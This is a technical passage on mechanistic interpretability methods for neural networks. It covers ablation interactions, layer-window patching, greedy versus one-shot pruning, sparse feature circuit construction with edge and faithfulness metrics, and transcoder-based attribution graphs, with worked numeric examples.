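Interactions can be modest in other cases. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports a relative interaction of 0.124 between an attention head and an MLP in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on one prompt from the task with two names.

The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated features in a model trained on gene activity. Removing two features together had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three from the same biological pathway had 59%. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 94% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. The paper interprets this as redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no gates that need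 several features at once.

Removing two features together should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects if either could do the job alone (a max), and less if the job needs both (a min). The results therefore fit features that are both needed, or that act through one another, better than they fit features that back each other up. They could also come from an effect that levels off once most of the damage is done.

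### Windows of adjacent layers

Researchers have long patched several neighbouring layers together when patching single layers has little effect. The best-known example is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model could no longer predict the answer, and then restored clean activations in a window of ten adjacent layers. Restoration had the largest effect in MLPs in the early middle of the network.

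Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much of that peak came from restoring several layers together. When they restored each MLP separately, the peak was weak. They then added up the separate effects within each window and compared the highest sum with the highest effect of restoring a whole window at once. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

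They suggest two explanations. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from flowing between its layers, which restoring a single layer can't do. Or the layers may carry out a computation together that none of them can complete alone. In both cases, restoring a layer helps more when its neighbours are also clean, as in the min rule. The negative interactions between adjacent layers in *Accordion* are consistent with this, because when units need one another, restoring them together recovers more than the sum of their individual effects, and ablating them together loses less.

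The metric probably accounts for some of the excess. These three ratios use the probability of the right answer, which is not linear in the logits. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one trails by 4 logits, so its probability is 1.8%. A layer that adds 2 logits raises the probability to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 points. Two such layers raise it to 50%, a gain of 48.2 points, which is 2.4 times the sum of the single gains even though their contributions to the logit add exactly. The metric can't explain all of the excess, because Zhang and Nanda found that the window's peak typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across their metrics, including the logit difference.

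A high score for a window of layers shows that something in the window matters, but not necessarily the central layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) follows a similar order with two models that read values from bar charts, restoring first one layer at a time, then windows of two and four layers. The windows generally recovered more, but different kinds of information still faded with depth in the same order. Niu and colleagues interpret the larger effect as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing. A merged ranking should therefore assign a window's score to the window as a whole, because dividing it among the layers would require an assumption about how they interact.

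### Removing two and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, borrow a design from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then reintroduce it to see whether the lost function returns. Their subject is a language model with 781 million parameters and four parallel residual streams in place of the usual one. At a given layer they set two streams to zero, measured the change in the output as a KL divergence, and then restored one of the two:

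recovery = 1 − (damage with one restored / damage with both removed)

The max rule would give a recovery of 100%, the min rule 0%, and two equal contributions that add would give 50%. These are the averages over layers:

| Pair of streams | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
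| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one alone recovers most of the loss. The gap is larger for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 recovers about 16 points more than restoring stream 1. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which both streams were necessary.

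Restoring one of two ablated streams is equivalent to ablating only the other, so the design compares single ablations with a joint one. The same comparison would work for two features or two layers.

Using KL divergence makes redundancy hard to establish here, though. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams shift the logits equally and in the same direction, removing both produces four times the divergence of removing one. Restoring either one then recovers 75% of the effect, even though their contributions add without any redundancy. Several figures in the table are close to 75%. Repeating the test with a logit difference would show how much redundancy remains.

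### Greedy removal and removal by rank

Researchers often use a ranking to decide which units to remove. One-shot removal scores every unit once and removes the k lowest-scoring units together. Greedy removal takes out the lowest-scoring unit, rescores the rest in the ablated network, and repeats.

Suppose the output is max(a, b) + 0.5c and all three units are 1, so the clean output is 1.5. Ablating each unit alone gives scores of 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.5 for c. Removing the two lowest-scoring units at once, a and b, lowers the output to 0.5. A greedy search first removes a, which leaves the output unchanged. Unit b then scores 1 and c still scores 0.5, so the search removes c next, which leaves an output of 1.

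Most of the evidence comes from pruning. *Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025) removed a quarter of the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 9.26 after one-shot removal and 7.08 after greedy removal. One-shot removal tended to target consecutive layers that each looked dispensable, but removing them together did a lot of damage. This is the max pattern, the reverse of what *Accordion* found for adjacent layers, so the interaction between neighbouring layers can have either sign.

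The difference between one-shot and greedy removal grows with the number of units removed. *Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Lanaguage Models* (2025) found the same order by both methods when it removed fewer than three layers, but at six layers perplexity was almost twice as high with one-shot removal as with greedy removal. *Hopscotch* (2025) reports a loss of 0.2765 for one-shot removal of nine attention blocks and 0.2247 for greedy removal. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), greedy removal was better overall, but one-shot removal was slightly better on a few datasets.

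Greedy removal also takes more runs, since removing eight of 32 layers requires 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 ablations per input, compared with 32 for the one-shot method. This is still far fewer than the roughly 10.5 million needed to test every set of eight, and Mueller suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise. For SAE features, a researcher could use gradient estimates to rescore the remaining features after each removal, but this would introduce the errors described earlier.

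Removing a layer also damages the network used to score the remaining layers. *Prune&Comp* (2025) therefore compensates for the lost layer before scoring the rest, and *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) fits a repair for each candidate set before evaluating it. Such repairs make sense for building a smaller model, but less for causal attribution, because they change the network whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

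A more basic limitation of greedy removal is that it can miss causes. In the example, a and b are interchangeable, and greedy removal discards a only because of how the tie was broken. The surviving set is enough to produce most of the output, but it doesn't include every unit that can. To find a, the researcher has to remove b from the intact network and score the discarded units again.

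## From ranked features to circuit nodes and edges

A merged ranking lists features but does not show how they work together. A circuit adds this information as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges show which features act through which others. Marks and colleagues, in their work on sparse feature circuits, gave a procedure for turning a ranking over all layers into such a graph, and several later methods change one or more of its steps.

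### Building a sparse feature circuit

Their test case is subject-verb agreement. Suppose the clean input is "The teacher" and the matched input is "The teachers". The metric is the log probability of the right verb, "is", minus that of the wrong verb, "are". The procedure is:

1. Attach three SAEs to every layer, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Replace each vector with the sum of its features and its SAE error. This sum equals the original vector, so the network's output stays the same, but every feature and every error is now a separate node in the computation.
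2. Run the network on both inputs and record the two values of each node.
3. Estimate each node's score for replacing its clean value with its value on the matched input. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for this.
4. Average the scores over the examples and keep the nodes whose score, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold.
5. Score the edges between the remaining nodes, average these scores too, and keep the edges above a second threshold.
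6. Label the remaining features by reading the text that activates them and checking which words they promote.

If there are no matched inputs, zero serves as the replacement value.

Step 4 applies a single cutoff to the merged ranking, so problems with the merging also affect the circuit. Marks and colleagues compare raw scores without correcting for depth. A feature that the residual stream carries through five layers can become five nodes.

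The two ways of handling token positions described earlier also affect what the graph can show. If the same feature at the subject and at the verb counts as two nodes, an edge can show information moving from one word to the other. The graph can't show this movement if we sum over positions.

### Scoring the edges

An edge score measures how much of one feature's effect on the metric goes through one particular later feature. Let u be the earlier feature's clean activation, u′ its replacement, and d the later feature's activation. Replacing u changes d by about (∂d/∂u)(u′ − u), and a small change in d changes the metric M by ∂M/∂d times as much. With the usual sign for scores,

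edge score ≈ (∂M/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

This formula is enough when nothing lies between the two features, for example when a feature in the stream feeds a layer's MLP. Two features in the stream at successive layers need a correction. The earlier one can reach the later one by staying in the stream, or by passing through the attention part or the MLP in between. The derivative ∂d/∂u covers all of these routes, but the routes through attention and the MLP already have their own edges. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract them:

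edge score ≈ (∂M/∂d) · [∂d/∂u − Σ (∂d/∂m)(∂m/∂u)] · (u − u′)

The sum runs over the intermediate nodes m. In Pythia models, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so no route passes through both, and the formula subtracts each route once.

The two-layer network from earlier shows the effect of the correction. Layer 1 writes a = 1, the MLP in layer 2 writes b = a, and the output is a + 2b. With zero as the replacement value, the edges that leave a are:

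| Edge from a to | Score without the subtraction | Score with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature b in the MLP's output | 2 | 2 |
| The copy of a in the stream after layer 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature b in the stream after layer 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, the edges add up to 5, because the route through the MLP is counted twice. Subtracting brings the sum down to 3, the total effect of a.

The SAE error complicates calculating these derivatives. The error is the original vector minus the reconstruction, so adding the two together cancels the reconstruction and gives every feature a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant during differentiation. This would also block gradients from reaching earlier layers, so they copy the reconstruction's gradient directly to the original vector. Error nodes are whole vectors, and a naive calculation would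 need one backward pass for each component. Multiplying the vector by the gradient of the metric first gives a single number, which takes only one further pass to differentiate.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The usual test of a circuit is whether it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Let M(all) be the metric of the intact network, M(C) the metric when every node outside the circuit C has its average value, and M(∅) the metric when every node has its average value. Then

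faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(all) − M(∅))

Completeness applies the same fraction to everything outside the circuit:

completeness = (M(rest) − M(∅)) / (M(all) − M(∅))

To compute M(rest), the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the other nodes intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and fail the completeness test. If the output is max(a, b) and both units equal 1, a circuit that contains only a has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1 because b can produce the output alone, which shows that the circuit has missed a cause.

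Faithfulness and completeness can both fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For the published GPT-2 small circuit, the joint ablations in the previous section give a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61. The completeness is (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68 = −0.29, which is negative because removing the circuit alone reduced performance more than removing every head did.

Average faithfulness can also hide uneven results across prompts. In an informal 2025 project on Gemma-2-2B, researchers calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt, using a circuit of about 1,000 nodes for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. The average was 0.83, but on some prompts the model barely preferred the right verb, so the denominator of the faithfulness fraction was close to zero and the result was extreme. On the third of prompts where the model had a clear preference, the average was only 0.53.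 The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Marks and colleagues average the metrics before dividing, which prevents the extreme values but would still hide a split like this.

The number of nodes a circuit needs depends on what replaces the omitted ones. In another informal experiment, on a tiny model trained on Shakespeare, researchers filled in each omitted feature with its value in contexts where the kept features had similar activations. The resulting circuits were roughly half as large as those found with zero ablation. For one prompt, the circuit had 20 features instead of 59, with similar error. The smaller circuit is easier to read, but the replacement restores much of what the omitted features would have contributed, so the model may still depend on those features.

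### Features against neurons

In 2024, Marks and colleagues tested their procedure on Pythia-70M with four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentences. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, which otherwise required ablating hundreds of neurons. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because many features in the first layers respond to particular words that did not recur in the test sentences.

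A circuit small enough to read explained much less of the model's performance. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", a node threshold of 0.1 gave a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account is plausible, but it covers only about a fifth of the performance.

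Neuron circuits can now match circuits built from SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agreement tests on Llama-3.1-8B and reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. They used the activations inside the MLP, whereas earlier comparisons had used the components of the vector that the MLP writes to the residual stream. A nonlinear function acts on each internal activation separately, which gives each neuron a distinct role. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which needs one backward pass instead of ten and closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

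The advantage of features over neurons in 2024 therefore seems to have come largely from which neurons were compared and which estimate was used. Features may still be easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues recruited people to rate both, and the raters found features much clearer, although the neurons came from the older comparison. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 that had clear descriptions.

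Arora and colleagues also compared two kinds of edge between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. One kind measures a neuron's total effect on another, and the other measures only the direct effect, leaving out routes through other MLPs. The direct edges gave better circuits, and about 100,000 of them, a tenth of the candidates, were enough for a faithfulness of over 80%. This supports the subtraction in the edge formula above, which also removes routes that have edges of their own.

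### SAE errors as nodes

Marks and colleagues keep the SAE errors as nodes because the circuits work badly without them. In their SAEs, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of activation variance. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage to the model, while removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted it.

An error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector that nobody has interpreted, which distorts comparisons of circuit size. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE leaves more information in its error, so a circuit can reach the same faithfulness with fewer nodes. Comparing circuits by node count can therefore make the circuit from a worse SAE appear better.

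The Gemma-2-2B project examined what the errors contribute. In the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, the errors of the residual stream mostly fed one another until layer 17. The error there strongly influenced a layer 18 feature for plural subjects, and the errors' scores then dropped sharply. The researchers suspected that the errors contained this feature in an unfinished form. They mean-ablated the errors at the last token in all but the final two layers, then restored the clean values of selected features:

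| Features restored | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject feature at layer 18 | almost unchanged |
| Top 25 features at layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| Top 25 features at layers 18 and 19 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Top 3 features at layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

Restoring the plural-subject feature alone did not repair the damage from removing the errors, so the simplest version of their idea was wrong. But restoring a small group of later features can repair most of it. The location of the damage also fits their idea. When the researchers ablated the errors of four adjacent layers at a time, ablating layers 14 to 17 did the most damage, and windows starting at layer 18 or later had little effect.

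These experiments do not show what the errors contain. They may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or partial results that several layers combine into a feature. By layer 21, the stream probably contains most of what the model needs to choose the verb, so restoring clean features there could repair the output in either case. The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting the errors to zero should disturb the network more than setting them to their average, yet it made the restoration more successful. The researchers had no explanation for this.

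### When a feature affects only other features

Step 4 of the procedure keeps a node only if it affects the output. Mueller argues that this test can exclude features essential to the mechanism, because a feature can help produce an important later feature without measurably affecting the output.

He illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. C can therefore depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. This means that counterfactual dependence, which ablation measures, is not always transitive.

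A network can contain the same pattern. Suppose that a = 1, that a later feature b copies a, and that the output is 1 − a + b:

| Run | a | b | Output | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Ablate a and let b respond | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating a removes b completely, and ablating b removes the whole output, but a scores 0. Edge scores would show that the route from a through b contributes 1 and the direct route from a to the output contributes −1. However, the procedure discards a in step 4, before it scores any edges.

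Dependence is transitive if a can produce every value b can take and every route from a to the output passes through b. Mueller takes these conditions from Joseph Halpern. The example violates the second condition. Mueller expects most features in real networks to violate both, because many other features also influence b and the number of alternative routes grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Every route passes through the whole residual stream vector between two layers, but that vector is too coarse to interpret.

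Exact cancellation is probably rare, but a threshold treats small effects as zero, and an early feature can also have a small effect because it is one of many that contribute to a later feature. If an important feature scores 0.5 and ten earlier features each supply a tenth of it, each of the ten scores only about 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the important feature and discard all ten features that produce it.

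### The succession feature

Mueller gives a real case from Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had also built circuits automatically, by grouping pieces of text on which the model seemed to make similar predictions and running their procedure on each group. In one group, the model continued numbered lists, for example predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Some features in the circuit copied patterns from earlier in the text, while a more general feature in the layer 3 attention output promoted the next item in a sequence. This succession feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it.

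Mueller reran the procedure using the activation of the succession feature as the metric instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features and edges that were missing from the first. Layer 0 features detect particular numbers, layer 1 features detect sequences of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features detect increasing sequences. A second chain runs from features for commas, to features for commas inside lists of numbers, to features for the lists themselves. Judging by the inputs, the succession feature seems to deal mainly with numbers, which was not clear from the first circuit.

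The case shows that a search aimed at the output can miss the steps that produce a node it has found, but it does not show why. The effects of those steps on the output may have cancelled, as in the boulder example, or been too small to pass the threshold. This is also a single case in a very small model.

Repeating the search for every node would quickly make the circuit unreadable. The search for one feature alone turned up some doubtful inputs, such as features that respond to numbers in a certain citation format. These may reflect the texts in that group more than how the model handles succession. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependencies, choosing them with more varied inputs to exclude features that matter only in a narrow context, and testing the result on different data. Knowing which features affect the output may be enough to edit or prune a model, but predicting how it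 will behave on new inputs also requires knowing how those features arise.

Some preliminary evidence supports looking beyond output scores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in a comparison published in May 2026, using features' downstream connections improved predictions of an intervention's effects. The predicted rankings still contained substantial errors, and the researchers described the problem of choosing features as far from solved.

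### Edges measured by ablation

Another way to find local dependencies is to ablate a feature and record how much every later feature changes, without using an output metric. Kendiukhov (2026) did this in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* with Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Two features are connected by an edge if ablating the earlier one changes the later one by more than half a standard deviation on average, in a consistent direction across cells. Because this threshold is relative to the later feature's variation, a change that is small in absolute terms can count as an edge.

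Kendiukhov ablated 30 features at each of four layers. Ablating a layer 0 feature changed more than 200 features on average in each of the next few layers, and still changed 58 in layer 17, the last one. In about 80% of the edges, ablating the earlier feature lowered the later one. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, but under the sign convention used here they are positive, because the earlier feature supports the later one.

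*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* extends this to all 4,065 sufficiently active features of layer 5. The ablations took 17.7 hours and produced 1,393,850 edges to features in layers 6, 11 and 17. The paper describes this as a 27-fold increase over the 52,116 edges in the earlier study, but that figure covers 120 features at four layers, and it is also lower than the earlier study's own layer totals, which add up to 164,872. The results for layer 5 allow a fairer comparison:

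| | Selected features | All active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features ablated | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per feature and later layer | 116 | 114 |

The two studies found nearly the same number of edges per feature per later layer, so the smaller number of cells does not seem to have inflated the count. The full sweep found more edges because it covered more features.

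It also found important features that the earlier selection would have missed. Kendiukhov had chosen features with clear biological labels, but eight of the 20 features with the most edges have no label. Unlabeled features make up 46% of the whole set, so knowing whether a feature has a label is little help in predicting how many edges it has.

Keeping every local dependency takes a lot of computation and produces many edges. A layer 5 feature has 343 edges on average to only three later layers, and a few features have more than 2,000. A graph of all layers would take many times the 17.7 hours and would be unreadable without another criterion for selecting edges. A feature's edge count is a poor substitute for an output score, because a feature can influence thousands of others that make no difference to the behaviour under study.

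Edges found in this way measure total effects, including effects that pass through intermediate features. Kendiukhov describes a chain in which a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 drives another at layer 5, which drives a cell-division feature at layer 17. The layer 0 feature also has its own edge to the layer 17 feature, which Kendiukhov interprets as a connection that bypasses layer 5. But the chain alone would produce this edge, because ablating the first feature weakens the second, which weakens the third. Finding a bypass would require ablating the layer 0 feature while holding the layer 5 feature at its clean value. Long-lasting effects are also ambiguous, since when a DNA-metabolism feature at layer 5 affects DNA-metabolism features at layers 6 and 10, the residual stream may just be carrying the same feature forward.

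### Edges without ablation

Estimating edges from ordinary activations takes much less computation. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict the features z′ of a later layer from the features z of an earlier one with a linear regression:

minimise ‖z′ − Aᵀz‖² + λ‖A‖₁, summed over the inputs

‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in A. The penalty λ pushes most of them to zero, and each nonzero coefficient is an edge. The method needs only one forward run per input to collect the activations. On a benchmark of 16 small artificial networks with known circuits, and on the task with two names, it matched the accuracy of gradient-based methods in less time. Those tests used attention heads and other large components. SAE features have no known correct circuit to compare against, so Yin and colleagues relied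 on a case study and a practical application.

The method's weakness is that features can be correlated without one causing the other. If an earlier feature activates both u and d, then u helps to predict d even if ablating u would not change d. Yin and colleagues present their graph as a map of the strongest dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects. The graph may be most useful for narrowing down which features to ablate.

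Agreement between correlation and ablation can be misleading too. Kendiukhov found that 91% to 95% of the features affected by ablation also appeared as targets in a separate graph of features that tend to fire together, and took this as validation of both methods. But that graph's targets included 89% to 95% of all the features in the same layers, so a random selection would have overlapped almost as much.

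### SAEs at only a few layers

Attaching three SAEs to every layer of an 80-layer model would require 240 SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* proposes using only four, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. Later layers receive information only through the residual stream, so each SAE should capture everything the layers after it use. Reconstruction errors accumulate less with so few SAEs, and the researchers left out error nodes.

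They also replaced the threshold with a learned mask, which gives every feature a switch. Training adjusts all the switches together so that the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's with as few features on as possible. A threshold can select a feature whose effect depends on a later feature that the circuit leaves out. A learned mask should avoid this because training evaluates the selected features as a group. In their tests, masks reached higher faithfulness than integrated gradients with the same number of features, and one circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

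A mask may also select features that can produce the right answer but that the full model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers removed random parts of a 55-node agreement circuit from both the circuit and the full model. Performance fell by similar amounts in both, and removing the whole circuit reduced the full model to chance. A mask can still drop one of two interchangeable causes, as greedy removal can.

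Researchers used one circuit to correctly predict that the model would make a mistake. The task was to say what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary. If the name is not among the keys, Python prints an error message. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words, so the researchers wrote a dictionary in which the name appeared as a value instead of a key. The right answer was an error message, but the model gave it a probability of only 7.8% and gave 66% to the digit "1".

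The objection to this approach is that it skips most of the computation. One reader pointed out that an SAE on only the final layer would reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly but explain almost nothing about how the model arrived at it. The researchers agreed that their circuits may not show how or when the model computes something, but argued that it is still useful to know which representations matter at a few bottlenecks and how they change from one to the next. The method also does not score edges, and the lines in their diagrams only show the directions in which attention can move information.

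Skipping layers does not remove carried features either. In the task with two names, a name that the model reads at the beginning and writes at the end needs a feature in all four SAEs, even if no layer in between changes it. The circuits for this task were correspondingly large. The researchers suggest training each SAE on the difference between the stream at one point and the stream ten layers earlier. A name that passes through unchanged would then no longer need a feature in every SAE, though the intermediate steps within those ten layers would remain hidden.

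## Graphs of direct effects in replacement models

Merging total effects counts the same contribution several times, while direct effects on the output give many early features a score of zero. Another approach is to measure each feature's direct effect on every later feature and on the output, then add up the paths. The scores of early features then include their effects through later features, and each link appears in the graph only once.

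MLPs are the main obstacle to measuring direct effects between features. Two SAE features at different layers usually have an MLP between them, and its response to one feature depends on everything else in its input. A link measured on one prompt may therefore not hold on another. To avoid this problem, researchers replace the MLPs with sparse approximations whose features connect through fixed weights. The resulting copy of the network is called a replacement model.

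### Transcoders

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a way to trace circuits with transcoders. A transcoder reads an MLP's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

The vector z holds the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector e (a row of Wₑ), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector d (a column of W_d), which it writes to the output. Training minimises

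‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the second term penalises using many features at once. An SAE has nearly the same form, but it reconstructs its own input, so it describes what a vector contains and not how the MLP computes it.

If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to j's input at the same token is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so only the activation zᵢ changes between prompts. If the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the contribution is 2. A feature can also affect a later token through an attention head, and the contribution then depends on how much the head attends to the feature's token.

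The fixed weights can reveal what a feature does without any example text. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small with the embeddings of all tokens. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Eastern European surnames.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Using a separate transcoder for each layer doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. Suppose layer 1 writes a feature and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 each detect and strengthen it. Three separate transcoders would describe this as a chain of three features with the same meaning.

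Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ Wᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for k = 1, …, l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for active features. In the example, one feature at layer 1 can write all three contributions, so the chain becomes a single node. Unlike an ordinary crosscoder feature, this feature has a definite starting layer.

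In real graphs, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give much shorter paths than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven features, all for Copenhagen, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. For one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

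The shorter graph can also be wrong about the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the CLT predicts the right MLP outputs through a different mechanism.

### Building an attribution graph

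An attribution graph describes how the model produced one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the factors that its normalisation steps divide by, and every MLP output.
2. Swap each MLP for the CLT's prediction plus an error term that makes up the difference. Hold the errors, attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.
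3. Create a node for every active feature at every token position, every input token, every error and each likely next token.
4. Compute the direct effect of each node on each later one.
5. Normalise these edges and add up all the paths to find each node's influence on the output.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence.
7. Group the remaining features that do the same job.

Step 2 produces the local replacement model, which has exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear parts are the thresholds that switch features on.

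In step 4, the edge from a source s to a target t is

aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ combines every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. No route passes through another feature, because the calculation stops gradients at the MLP outputs. It also stops them at the attention patterns and normalisation factors. One backward pass gives all the edges into a target, and for a feature, these edges add up to its input before the threshold.

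Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the result with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. The letter-promoting features then activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers then combine features into "supernodes" by hand. For example, they combine three features that respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, matters here.

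### What the path sum measures

The two-layer network from earlier, with a = 1, b = a and an output of a + 2b = 3, shows why adding up paths works. Its weights are 1 from a to b, 1 from a to the output and 2 from b to the output. The matrix W holds these weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. W² then contains the combined weights of all two-step paths, W³ those of all three-step paths, and so on.

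| Feature | Direct path to the output | Path through b | Sum | Ablation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | none | 2 | 2 |

The sums equal the total effects found by ablation. (If a feature's activation isn't 1, its sum has to be multiplied by the activation once.) For a larger graph, one formula adds up paths of every length:

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

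where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms because features influence only later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues apply this formula to a normalised matrix A. They replace every edge with its absolute value, then divide it by the sum of all the edges into the same target, so each target's inputs add up to 1. They then compute B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. To get a node's influence, they add up its entries in the rows of B for the possible next tokens, weighting each entry by that token's probability.

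If all edges are positive, normalising changes only the units in which influence is measured. In the two-layer network, the output gets 1/3 of its input from a and 2/3 from b, while b gets all its input from a. The influence of a is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and the influence of b is 2/3. These equal the total effects of a and b, 3 and 2, divided by the output.

Negative edges make a bigger difference. In the previous section's example, where b copies a and the output is 1 − a + b, removing a has no effect because its two paths cancel. Taking absolute values removes the minus sign, so the paths add instead. Leaving out the constant, a and b each supply half of the output's input. This gives a an influence of ½ directly and ½ through b, for a total of 1, the highest in the graph.

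Influence therefore measures how much of the computation runs through a feature, not how much the output would change without it. This is useful for building a circuit, because it keeps features like a, which a threshold on total effects would discard. But it also makes influence a poor substitute for an ablation score when ranking causes.

Influence scores also overlap. In the two-layer network they add up to 5/3, because the path through b counts towards both features. The pruning rule keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the summed influence. Since this sum counts a path once for every node along it, the nodes it keeps do not necessarily explain 80% of the output.

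### How closely the replacement matches

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original model perfectly, so the match is not evidence of the CLT's quality. A harder test runs the replacement model without the error terms and lets attention respond to the changes. In this test, the largest CLT (10 million features) for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites this figure.

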